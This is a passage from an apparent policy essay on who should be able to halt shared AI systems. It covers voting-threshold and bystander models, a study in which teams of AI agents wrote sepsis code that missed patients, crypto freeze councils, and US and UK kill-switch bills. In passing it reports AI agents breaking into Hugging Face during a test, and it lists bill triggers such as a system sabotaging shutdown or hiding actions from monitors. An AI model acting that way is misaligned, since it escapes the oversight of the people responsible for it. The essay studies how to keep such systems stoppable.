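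The number of companies involved has since grown. The October 2025 terms required products offered through OpenAI's API to run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to heise online's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules*. An April 2026 amendment kept Microsoft as OpenAI's primary cloud provider but let OpenAI offer its products through others, W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access* (2026) reports. If another cloud company runs its own copies of a model, fully withdrawing that model also requires that company's cooperation.

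Public documents give more detail about who can block a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model, even one that met OpenAI's risk thresholds. Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Such a board is weak protection if one partner can run the model without its approval. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024, after first denying it, that it had done so with an early version of GPT-4, which it tested in its Bing search engine in India.

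Commercial contracts usually include suspension rights, and these may well too, but the people on a night shift still need to know what those rights are. Transocean's crew had a list of people who could order a disconnect, but Pleasant still thought he needed approval.

### How far the industrial cases apply to AI

Naming the person in charge, and protecting that person from the consequences of a reasonable mistake, should work about as well in an AI venture as on an oil rig. Doing so costs little and does not depend on the technology. OpenAI did not promise to settle who may pause its systems until after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the offshore industry similarly settled its chain of command after the Macondo blowout. Protection may be harder to arrange for AI, because the partners in an oil field share the cost of a halt, while an AI supplier's customers can each bring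 a separate claim against it. Proposals for an AI equivalent of the grid operator try to settle both who is in charge and how to protect them.

These reforms help much less when nobody recognises the danger. The crews on Tartan and Claymore could see Piper burning, but hosts and developers often cannot see what a customer's agent is doing. Their position is closer to that of FirstEnergy's control room operators after the alarms failed. A clear right to shed load would have been useless to those operators until someone looked at a screen that showed the problem.

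Governments also have more control over oil platforms and aircraft than over AI systems. A platform stays in one place, and British regulators can close it if they do not accept its safety case. A country that bans an aircraft can see whether one is on its runway. Stargate can switch on a new building without a regulator approving a safety case, and a national ban on a model does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

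The vendor's program may keep retrying payments that the bank refuses, just as Tartan kept pumping into the shared pipeline. For an agent that spends money, the vendor could instead make the program stop by default when the bank stops accepting payments, and resume only after someone at the bank approves.

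## Should one party be able to stop the system, or must several agree?

Suppose the bank, the vendor, the developer and the two hosts each have a button for halting the payments agent for everyone. If one press is enough, a nervous engineer at any of them can stop every customer's payments. If all five must press, the agent keeps paying reminders until the most reluctant party agrees. The right number of presses to require depends on how often the holders would fail to press in a real emergency, how often they would press in a false one, and how much harm each mistake would do.

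### Why five buttons can be worse than one

Adding more stop buttons may not make the system safer, because each holder may leave the pressing to somebody else. Whoever presses loses fees, annoys customers and may face claims, while all five benefit from the halt. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Each of *n* parties gains *b* if the system halts, whoever halts it. A party that acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*, and no party can see what the others are doing. If there is only one party, it always acts, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero. If there are several, each would prefer that another party act.

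Say that each party stays idle with probability *q*. A party that acts is sure of *b* − *c*. A party that waits gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 parties all stay idle too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). In equilibrium acting and waiting must be worth the same, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

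Nobody acts when all *n* stay idle. The probability of that is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If a halt costs the party that orders it a quarter of what that party gains from it, the formula gives these results:

| Parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 25%, the ratio of cost to benefit. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that this chance also rises with group size if only one volunteer has to do the job, however many come forward. An agreement that only one volunteer bears the cost of a halt would therefore not solve the problem.

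If the five parties protected whoever pressed in good faith, reducing the harm to that party from a quarter of the benefit to a twentieth, the chance that nobody acted would fall from 18% to about 2%. Another remedy is to decide beforehand whose job it is to press. The game has *n* further equilibria, one for each party, in which that party acts and the rest rely on it. Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually cannot reach these without coordination, which naming someone in advance provides.

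The model assumes that people decide at random whether to press the button, which real people don't do, and that everyone already knows the danger is real. Still, its main prediction, that each person is less likely to act when others could, is easy to test.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on camera

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students hear, over an intercom, what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026), a blog post that applies the research to AI product teams, 85% of participants intervened when they thought only they could hear, and 31% when they thought four others could hear too.

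If each of five people has a 31% chance of helping, at least one of them helps about 84% of the time. The four extra bystanders barely changed the victim's chance of getting help. The 84% figure is close to the model's result for five parties, but this is partly luck, because the model's cost of a quarter was only an illustration.

People may be less likely to report a problem when they can see each other hesitate. In another of the pair's experiments, smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three quarters of those sitting alone reported it, but in groups of three, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. If each group member had independently reported it at the same rate as people alone, somebody would have done so about 98% of the time. The people in groups apparently took each other's calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

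Bystanders appear much more likely to help in real emergencies. The psychologist Richard Philpot and his colleagues later studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

An AI halt probably resembles the intercom case more than the street fights. People in a street can all see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. On the Monday of the double payments, the developer can't see the invoices, and the vendor doesn't know whether the bank has already acted.

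### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave a problem for each other to handle. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 12 tasks and found that they behaved less ethically than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then examined why.

In one test, researchers had agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, so no program could do both, and the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project-manager agent split it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. The researchers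 used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the lone agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two weakest models.

The remedies the researchers tested are relevant to deciding who should be able to stop a system. They first told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. This did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. In another test, the project manager named one of the eight agents as safety lead, with the power to change any file. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught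 by 26 points, slightly more than the 24 points gained by using a single agent instead of a team. The gain was 79 points with Mythos Preview. There was no gain with Opus 4.1, whose teams had already done nearly as well as its single agents.

To see what the lead changed, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the fault. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit. The researchers caution that the 76% is not a causal estimate, because they assigned team structures at random but only observed the behaviours.

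The lead helped much less in a second test, in which the agents had to build a news recommender and keep misinformation out of it. It improved the safety score by only 1.5 points on average, which could easily be chance. A lead combined with a written safety specification gained 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. In the ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis test. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command did better than a lone agent, at least with Opus 4.1.

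The agents had to repair a program they were building, not halt a system, and all of them were Claude models, so the percentages probably don't apply to banks and cloud companies. But the experiment did compare giving everyone responsibility with giving it to one member, a comparison that industrial accidents rarely allow. In the sepsis test, one member with a clear job did far better than eight who all had permission.

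### How many of the five must agree?

A lone holder can also be wrong in the other direction and halt a system that was working properly. Requiring several presses guards against this. Suppose that each of the five holders presses with a probability of 0.6 in a real emergency and 0.05 in a false alarm, and that they judge independently. In a real emergency all five fail to press with probability 0.4^5, about 1%, so a rule of one press halts the agent 99% of the time. The binomial formula gives the other figures:

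| Presses needed | Real emergencies halted | False alarms halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | Almost none |

Requiring a simple majority, as many committees would by default, fails to stop the system in almost a third of real emergencies. Requiring only two presses looks much better by comparison.

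Whether to require more than one press depends on how much harm missed emergencies and needless halts do. Requiring two presses instead of one misses 8 more of every 100 real emergencies and avoids 20 needless halts in every 100 false alarms. If real emergencies and false alarms are equally common, one press is better when a missed emergency does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless halt. Requiring a third press misses another 23 of every 100 real emergencies and avoids only 2 more needless halts in every 100 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a needless halt does about eleven times as much harm as a missed emergency.

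False alarms usually outnumber real ones. If there are a hundred false alarms for every real emergency, requiring one press to halt the system is best only when a missed emergency does more harm than about 265 needless halts. Requiring two is best when it does as much harm as about 9 to 265 needless halts, and requiring three or more is best below that. Two presses could well be right for the payments agent, because an hour's pause in bill payments does little harm, and so does a double payment that an honest supplier returns. If the agent were breaking into other companies' systems, a missed emergency might do thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm, so one press should be enough.

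In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out a general rule for how many members of a committee should have to approve an investment project. Their equations can also be applied to a decision to halt a system. They found that a majority is the best requirement in one special case, where members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and a project picked at random would break even. They also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should grow more slowly than the membership.

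They compared committees with hierarchies, in which a proposal reaches each level only if the level below has approved it. A hierarchy accepts exactly what a unanimous committee of the same size would accept. Companies may adopt such a rule without noticing. If an engineer at the vendor must convince a team leader, who must convince a director, and each would independently back a halt in 60% of real emergencies, the company halts in only 22% of them. Halting also takes longer, because the three decide one after another. In the opposite structure, a "polyarchy", any one member can approve. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies, though they were comparing economic systems, not emergency stops.

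### The unilateralist's curse

If any one party can stop the system, unnecessary shutdowns become more likely as the number of parties grows. If each of the vendor's thirty-one client banks could halt the agent for all the others, and each independently did so in 5% of false alarms, about 80% of false alarms would lead to a shutdown.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider any step that several well-meaning people could each take alone. If each acts on personal judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because one member who overrates the benefits is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which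 discourages acting alone. One way to follow it is to pool everyone's evidence before anyone acts, but there may not be time for that in an emergency.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle and defends people who act without waiting for general consent. China's early grounding of the 737 MAX supports this view, since a rule requiring all regulators to agree would have kept the aircraft flying for at least two more days.

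The curse is weaker for halts than the 80% suggests, because most halts are easy to reverse. If a bank stops the agent by mistake, the vendor can look into it and restart the agent that afternoon. The curse is stronger for restarts. Suppose that after a real emergency each of the five parties has a 20% chance of wrongly believing that the danger has passed. If any one of them can restart the agent, one will do so too early about 67% of the time. If three must agree, that falls to 6%. So the five parties can sensibly let one or two of them stop the agent but require three to restart it.

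### When the judgements are not independent

These figures assume that the holders judge separately. If all five watch the same dashboard and trust it completely, either all of them press or none do. Every rule in the table then halts the system in 60% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms. A rule of one press no longer catches nearly every real emergency, and a rule of three halts the system for about forty times as many false alarms as the table shows. The people in the smoky room had a similar problem, because they judged the danger by watching each other.

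The formula's results are also unreliable if only one party can see the danger. On Monday morning, only one of the five parties, the bank, knows about the double payments. If two parties must press stop, halting the system depends on how quickly the bank can convince the vendor. A sensible rule counts only the parties that can see the fault, or requires whoever raises the alarm to share the evidence with the rest.

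Finally, the rule can change how people behave. Holders who know that one press is enough may wait for somebody else to press, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If three presses are needed, a holder may press more casually, assuming that two others will check. Both habits would make the real results worse than those in the table.

### Emergency councils in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency networks have used nearly all of these rules with real money at stake. A blockchain, the shared record behind each network, is supposed to follow its code without anyone's discretion, but many networks and the financial services built on them let some group freeze funds or pause the code after a theft.

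In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 52 such interventions whose timing and outcome they could verify. Fixed sets of keyholders, sometimes a single person, contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes. Councils with a limited emergency mandate took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes open to everyone who held the network's tokens took days or weeks. Councils contained the damage in 54% of their cases, compared with 38% for keyholders. There were only nine council cases, and the thefts differed between groups, so this is weak evidence that councils work better, but their slower response does not seem to have badly hurt their results.

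Elem and Talmon also add something that the five-button table leaves out. In their model, the expected cost of an emergency power is

standing cost + the sum, over possible emergencies, of probability × (delay × damage per hour + disruption)

Users trust a system less when someone has the power to stop it, even if nobody ever uses that power. Designers sometimes let the power expire for that reason, which can leave the system unprotected in an attack. When thieves attacked the trading service Balancer in November 2025, its team could pause the newer pools of funds, but its power to pause some older pools had expired, and the thieves stole from those.

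The best-known council freeze of 2026 took place on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. On 18 April attackers stole about $292 million through KelpDAO, another service, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. Nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council must sign before it can act, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* by the law firm Travers Smith. Nine signed, and the council froze about $71 million. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* puts the freeze at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 20 April, roughly sixty hours after the theft by jemhs's count in *the bounded authority problem*.

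Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved stolen money to an address that nobody controls. The council changed one of the network's contracts so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief, transferred the money, and changed the contract back. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's token holders can release the money.

Sixty hours was fast enough only because the thief left the money where it was. Less than three weeks earlier, attackers took about $285 million from the Drift exchange in twelve minutes, which was too fast for any rule that required nine signatures.

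Arbitrum's council nearly did nothing. "The default was do nothing," Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, told an interviewer, according to Parameter. Griff Green, a council member, acknowledged that inaction carried no personal risk for the members, according to ZippFeed's summary of the interview, *Arbitrum Security Council reveals why it froze $72M*. The members faced the same incentives as the players in Diekmann's game, where the burden falls on the people who act.

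Most people who replied to the foundation's notice approved of the freeze, but several were uneasy about the power behind it. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited this to recovering stolen funds. But Greenfield also noted that the lending service Aave, which relied on slower votes, could not adjust its risk settings in time during the same crisis. Others objected that the council had never published the conditions under which it would act. An opinion piece, The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, calls for public triggers that anyone can verify, a vote by token holders within a fixed period, and automatic reversal if they don't approve. Travers Smith warns that a council could trace stolen money to the wrong person and take an innocent party's funds.

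The council used the same method again after thieves robbed Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. Tether and Circle, two companies that issue digital dollars and can each freeze them alone, blocked the thieves' balances within an hour, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The council froze about $30 million, roughly 0.5% of the $6.43 billion stolen, at 8:08 the next morning, Hong Kong time. It responded faster than it had in April. In *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) saw this as another reason to ask who controls the network's upgrades.

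Getting the money back is much slower. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance expected the release to take about 49 days, including two rounds of voting and a waiting period. Binance companies also offered the council's members unlimited cover against claims arising from the release. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by December the vote had passed its quorum of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour.

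| Freeze | Who had to agree | Delay | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Nine of twelve council members | About sixty hours | No published conditions for using the power |
| Tether and Circle, October 2026 | Each company alone | Under an hour | One company can block anyone's money |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 | Nine of twelve council members | By the next morning, Hong Kong time | A small group controls the network's code |

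Drift also had a security council, but it did not prevent the attack. The attackers posed as a trading firm, met the exchange's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own to win trust. They eventually obtained what Travers Smith compares to a blank cheque that the council had signed in advance, and used the council's powers to take about half of what the exchange held. Extra signatures add little protection if the same deception can obtain all of them.

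Some services use both rules. On the lending service Liqwid, the core team can stop part of the market with a single signature, within 5 to 15 minutes, if the price data fails. A separate group of guardians can also pause the service, but four of them must sign. Requiring more signatures for the broader halt makes sense because a mistaken halt does little damage when it affects only part of the market.

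For the payments agent, one press by the bank should be enough to freeze the bank's own queue. One press could also freeze the queues of all thirty-one banks, provided that the vendor or another bank reviews the evidence within a few hours. The parties then have to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. A writer in The Defiant proposes an automatic reversal for Arbitrum. Under that rule, the agent would switch back on even if the reviewer hadn't answered only because the one engineer who could judge the evidence was asleep. Leaving the agent off is the better default here, because the worst likely result is a day of late payments. A hospital that depends on its AI system might have to let it switch back on.

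## Who should hold the emergency stop?

Even if everyone agrees that one press is enough to halt the system, someone has to be ready to make it. A *designated stop holder* is a named person or body with the authority and the means to halt a shared system in an emergency. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament proposed giving that job to a government minister. It could also go to a company executive, an independent body modelled on electricity grid operators, the developers acting together, or several countries under an agreement.

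### The US Homeland Security secretary

California's legislature passed an early emergency-stop requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" before they trained any model that cost more than $100 million. The shutdown had to cover the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut down some customers' models. The bill did not give any official the power to order an immediate shutdown. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that people would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could switch off at any time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated models based on their size rather than how risky their uses were.

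The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would put an official in charge of the emergency stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill's text, dated 13 July, covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that runs such a system or builds it into another, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

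These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The payments agent needs an earlier version, but the department could decide not to require that measure.

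The secretary could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
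- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The thresholds are uneven. An accident that causes $90 million in damage may not qualify, while a system that hides one trivial action from a monitor does, even if nobody is harmed. The secretary must also wait until an incident has happened. Evidence that a model will probably fail within days is not enough unless the model has already concealed something or escaped control. However, the loss-of-control category is so broad that a determined secretary could probably apply it to many ordinary malfunctions.

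Before ordering a halt, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order must be proportionate. The company must preserve the model weights, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not say whether the order stays in force during the court case, so the company would presumably have to ask the judges to suspend it. The bill sets no end date for an order and no procedure for restarting the system.

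A company that defies an emergency order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The maximum fine would ruin a company that barely meets the revenue test and takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The attorney general could also sue, and a court order would be much harder to ignore.

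### How the American bill handles shared systems

Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty on developers. The bill would also cover a cloud company that runs a developer's model and sells access to it, if the company earned enough from the model. Covering cloud companies is useful because a developer cannot itself switch off the copies of its model on a service such as Amazon's Bedrock. The secretary would need to send orders to both companies, since nothing in the bill makes an order to one binding on the other.

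The vendor of the payments agent builds such a model into its product, but the bill would not cover the vendor unless it earned $500 million from it. The bill would also not cover a bank that ran a private copy of the model only for its own staff, because the bank would not be offering the model to anyone else. The secretary could send an order to the developer instead, but the developer cannot switch off a private copy.

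The revenue test may also miss new models. It counts what a company earned "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the individual model, a model released in June has no revenue from the year before, and the bill would not cover it until the following January at the earliest. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, this problem does not arise. The department must update both definitions every year and could settle this question and how to treat published weights.

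The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that it stopped being a test once the agents broke into another company, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency. The exclusion sensibly lets developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a federal shutdown. Congress could keep that protection but end it as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

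An administration could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical worry. Most of the bill's safeguards apply after an order is issued, and no judge or outside expert has to approve the order first. But the government can already act faster and with fewer limits by sending a letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June. A statute with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a way to go to court would be an improvement if Congress also stopped officials from using such letters for the same purpose, which the bill does not do.

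In late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### A British minister

The British proposal would let a minister act earlier, before a catastrophe has happened. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven MPs from several parties backed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting essential services from cyberattacks. New clause 12, set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let the government make regulations allowing a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The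 minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer system, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

Unlike the American bill, the clause also covers rehearsal and restart. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular drills. Before resuming after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If an operator neglected its preparations, the minister could have the building closed or the systems turned off. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel those measures or award compensation.

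The drafting has some gaps. Neglecting the preparations is an offence, but the clause does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order. The clause provides a route to the High Court for challenging the minister's direct intervention but not the original order, although a company could probably challenge that order through ordinary judicial review.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then proposed a similar clause, listed among the amendments in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Their clause adds prison terms of up to two years and extends the duties to "AI providers", who make AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. This suits shared systems better because the duties could also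 cover the companies that supply the model or the product. Sobel's version put the duties on whoever runs the building, who may know nothing about the software inside it.

The government rejected the idea in September. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathised with the decision because a British switch would turn off only the AI in British data centres.

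Britain cannot remove a model from the rest of the world, but many emergencies do not require that. If an agent in a London data centre were disrupting British hospitals, shutting it down there would stop that agent, even if the same model were still on sale in Virginia. If a hospital's own AI system were giving dangerous advice, turning it off would make the hospital's patients safer, whatever other countries did. Britain's limited reach matters most when an agent attacks from abroad, because a minister would then need help from the country where the agent runs.

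*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports another complaint, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A switch would not reduce that reliance. Heavy reliance also makes a minister less likely to use the switch, because an essential service with a single foreign supplier may have no fallback.

### An order to the customer

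The government rejected the kill switch but proposed a power that could do part of the same job. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that ministers wanted to be able to ban essential services from buying from risky suppliers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), published on 4 September, would let a minister order an organization to stop using, remove, disable or change a supplier's product if it could endanger national security. The order would bind the customer, so it would apply even if the supplier were outside Britain.

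This avoids much of the government's objection. A minister could order a British power company to cut off its access to an American AI service, and the company could do so by cancelling a credential, without the developer's help. The service would keep running for everyone else, including anyone using it to attack Britain.

The power would probably be slow to use. The minister must first specify in regulations which organizations can receive such orders, and both Houses of Parliament must normally approve those regulations. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect at once but would lapse after 28 days without approval. The minister must normally consult the customer and the supplier before giving an order, and must allow a reasonable period to carry it out. The checks on misuse include a published notice, unless secrecy is necessary, and an annual count of the orders.

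In October the government moved closer to its critics' position. The Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would explore using the bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, as well as ways to report near misses. The government also started planning for incidents involving AI agents, which it expects could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to. On 19 October, it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. More detailed rules would follow consultation with the industry.

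In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the new clause would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Foreign companies may resist such a broad power. But without information about an AI system, a minister with the power to halt it would have to rely on the companies to say when to do so. The bill was still before Parliament in late October.

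### An executive outside the product team

A minister will usually hear about a faulty AI system long after the company does. Instead of relying on a minister, a company could give one executive the right to halt its systems at any hour without asking whoever is responsible for sales or product launches. This would cost little and could start immediately.

Rocket launches provide a good model. At American launch sites, a range safety officer who works for the site, not the rocket's maker, can destroy a rocket that threatens people on the ground. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the officer on duty destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying. The officer has a separate radio link and follows limits that everyone agreed on before the launch, so nobody has to argue about the mission's value while the rocket is in the air. Many newer rockets carry a system that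 applies such limits automatically.

AI developers have created roles that partly resemble that of an emergency stop holder. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 required a "responsible scaling officer" to approve important decisions about training and releasing models. The company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. Kaplan had the knowledge and seniority to say no, but an officer who also leads research has an interest in the research continuing.

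A chief executive can pressure or replace the person who holds the emergency stop. Federal Reserve rules for large US banks offer a partial remedy. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the bank must not pay the officer in a way that discourages an honest view of the risks. An AI company could adopt similar rules for its stop holder, let only the board dismiss them, and require the board to explain any dismissal to the regulator. These measures would help little if the whole board wanted the system to keep running.

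The larger limitation is that an executive has no authority over other companies, so the bank's stop holder would still need a clause in the vendor's contract to have the queue frozen. If every company in the chain had appointed a stop holder, and the stop holders had exchanged phone numbers, the bookkeeper's news might have reached the right engineer before ten on Monday.

### An independent body like a grid operator

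North America's regional grid coordinators can give orders to utilities they do not own, under standards that the industry writes and, in the United States, a federal regulator approves. An AI coordinator could work the same way. Developers, hosts and large deployers would report incidents to it, and it could order any of them to suspend an account, an agent or a model. The law would protect companies that obeyed, so a vendor that froze payments at thirty-one banks on the coordinator's orders would not face lawsuits from those banks.

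A coordinating body would be most useful when the victim and the source of the harm are at different companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, a coordinator could have asked every leading developer the same day whether it was running a test that matched the attack.

The coordinator would find it much harder to detect trouble by itself. A grid operator can watch frequency and voltage, but no comparable measurement shows that AI agents across many companies are misbehaving. The coordinator could ask for customers' prompts and the agents' logs, but banks and hospitals would have good reason to refuse. The coordinator would do better to start with incident reports and a register of who runs which agents, and to request logs only after an alarm.

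In the Lords, Clement-Jones has proposed a body with some of these powers. Under another of the amendments that the UK Parliament published, Britain's AI Security Institute could set safety standards for the most advanced systems, inspect them, and require a company to suspend a system that failed to meet them. Its role would be closer to a safety inspector's than a grid operator's. The institute could act only if the system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services and the system broke a standard, so a new kind of danger might fall outside its powers. It is also part of the government, so it is less independent of ministers than a grid coordinator usually is.

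### Developers that pause together

A developer that stops work on a dangerous model may fall behind its rivals. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to reduce that disadvantage. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the danger, put safeguards in place and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

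Alaga and Schuett described four ways for developers to coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire one auditor to test all their models, or wait for a law that requires them to pause. The voluntary version is the easiest to start but also to abandon, since a company that keeps working while its rivals pause gains the most. A shared auditor would help because no company would have to trust a competitor's account of its own tests.

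Competition law is a serious obstacle because regulators may see a cartel when rivals agree to hold back products, even for good reasons. A pause could also help the leading companies, for example if they set a threshold that only a newcomer's model fails. Alaga and Schuett recognised the legal problem. A government could largely solve it by exempting pauses triggered by an independent evaluator from competition law and requiring the evaluator to publish its reasons.

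At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and none promised to stop if a competitor's model failed a test.

Coordinated pausing would suit a danger that appears in several laboratories at about the same time, such as a new ability to design weapons. It would be nearly useless against the double payments, because it halts research and releases, not the agents customers are already using.

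### An international agreement

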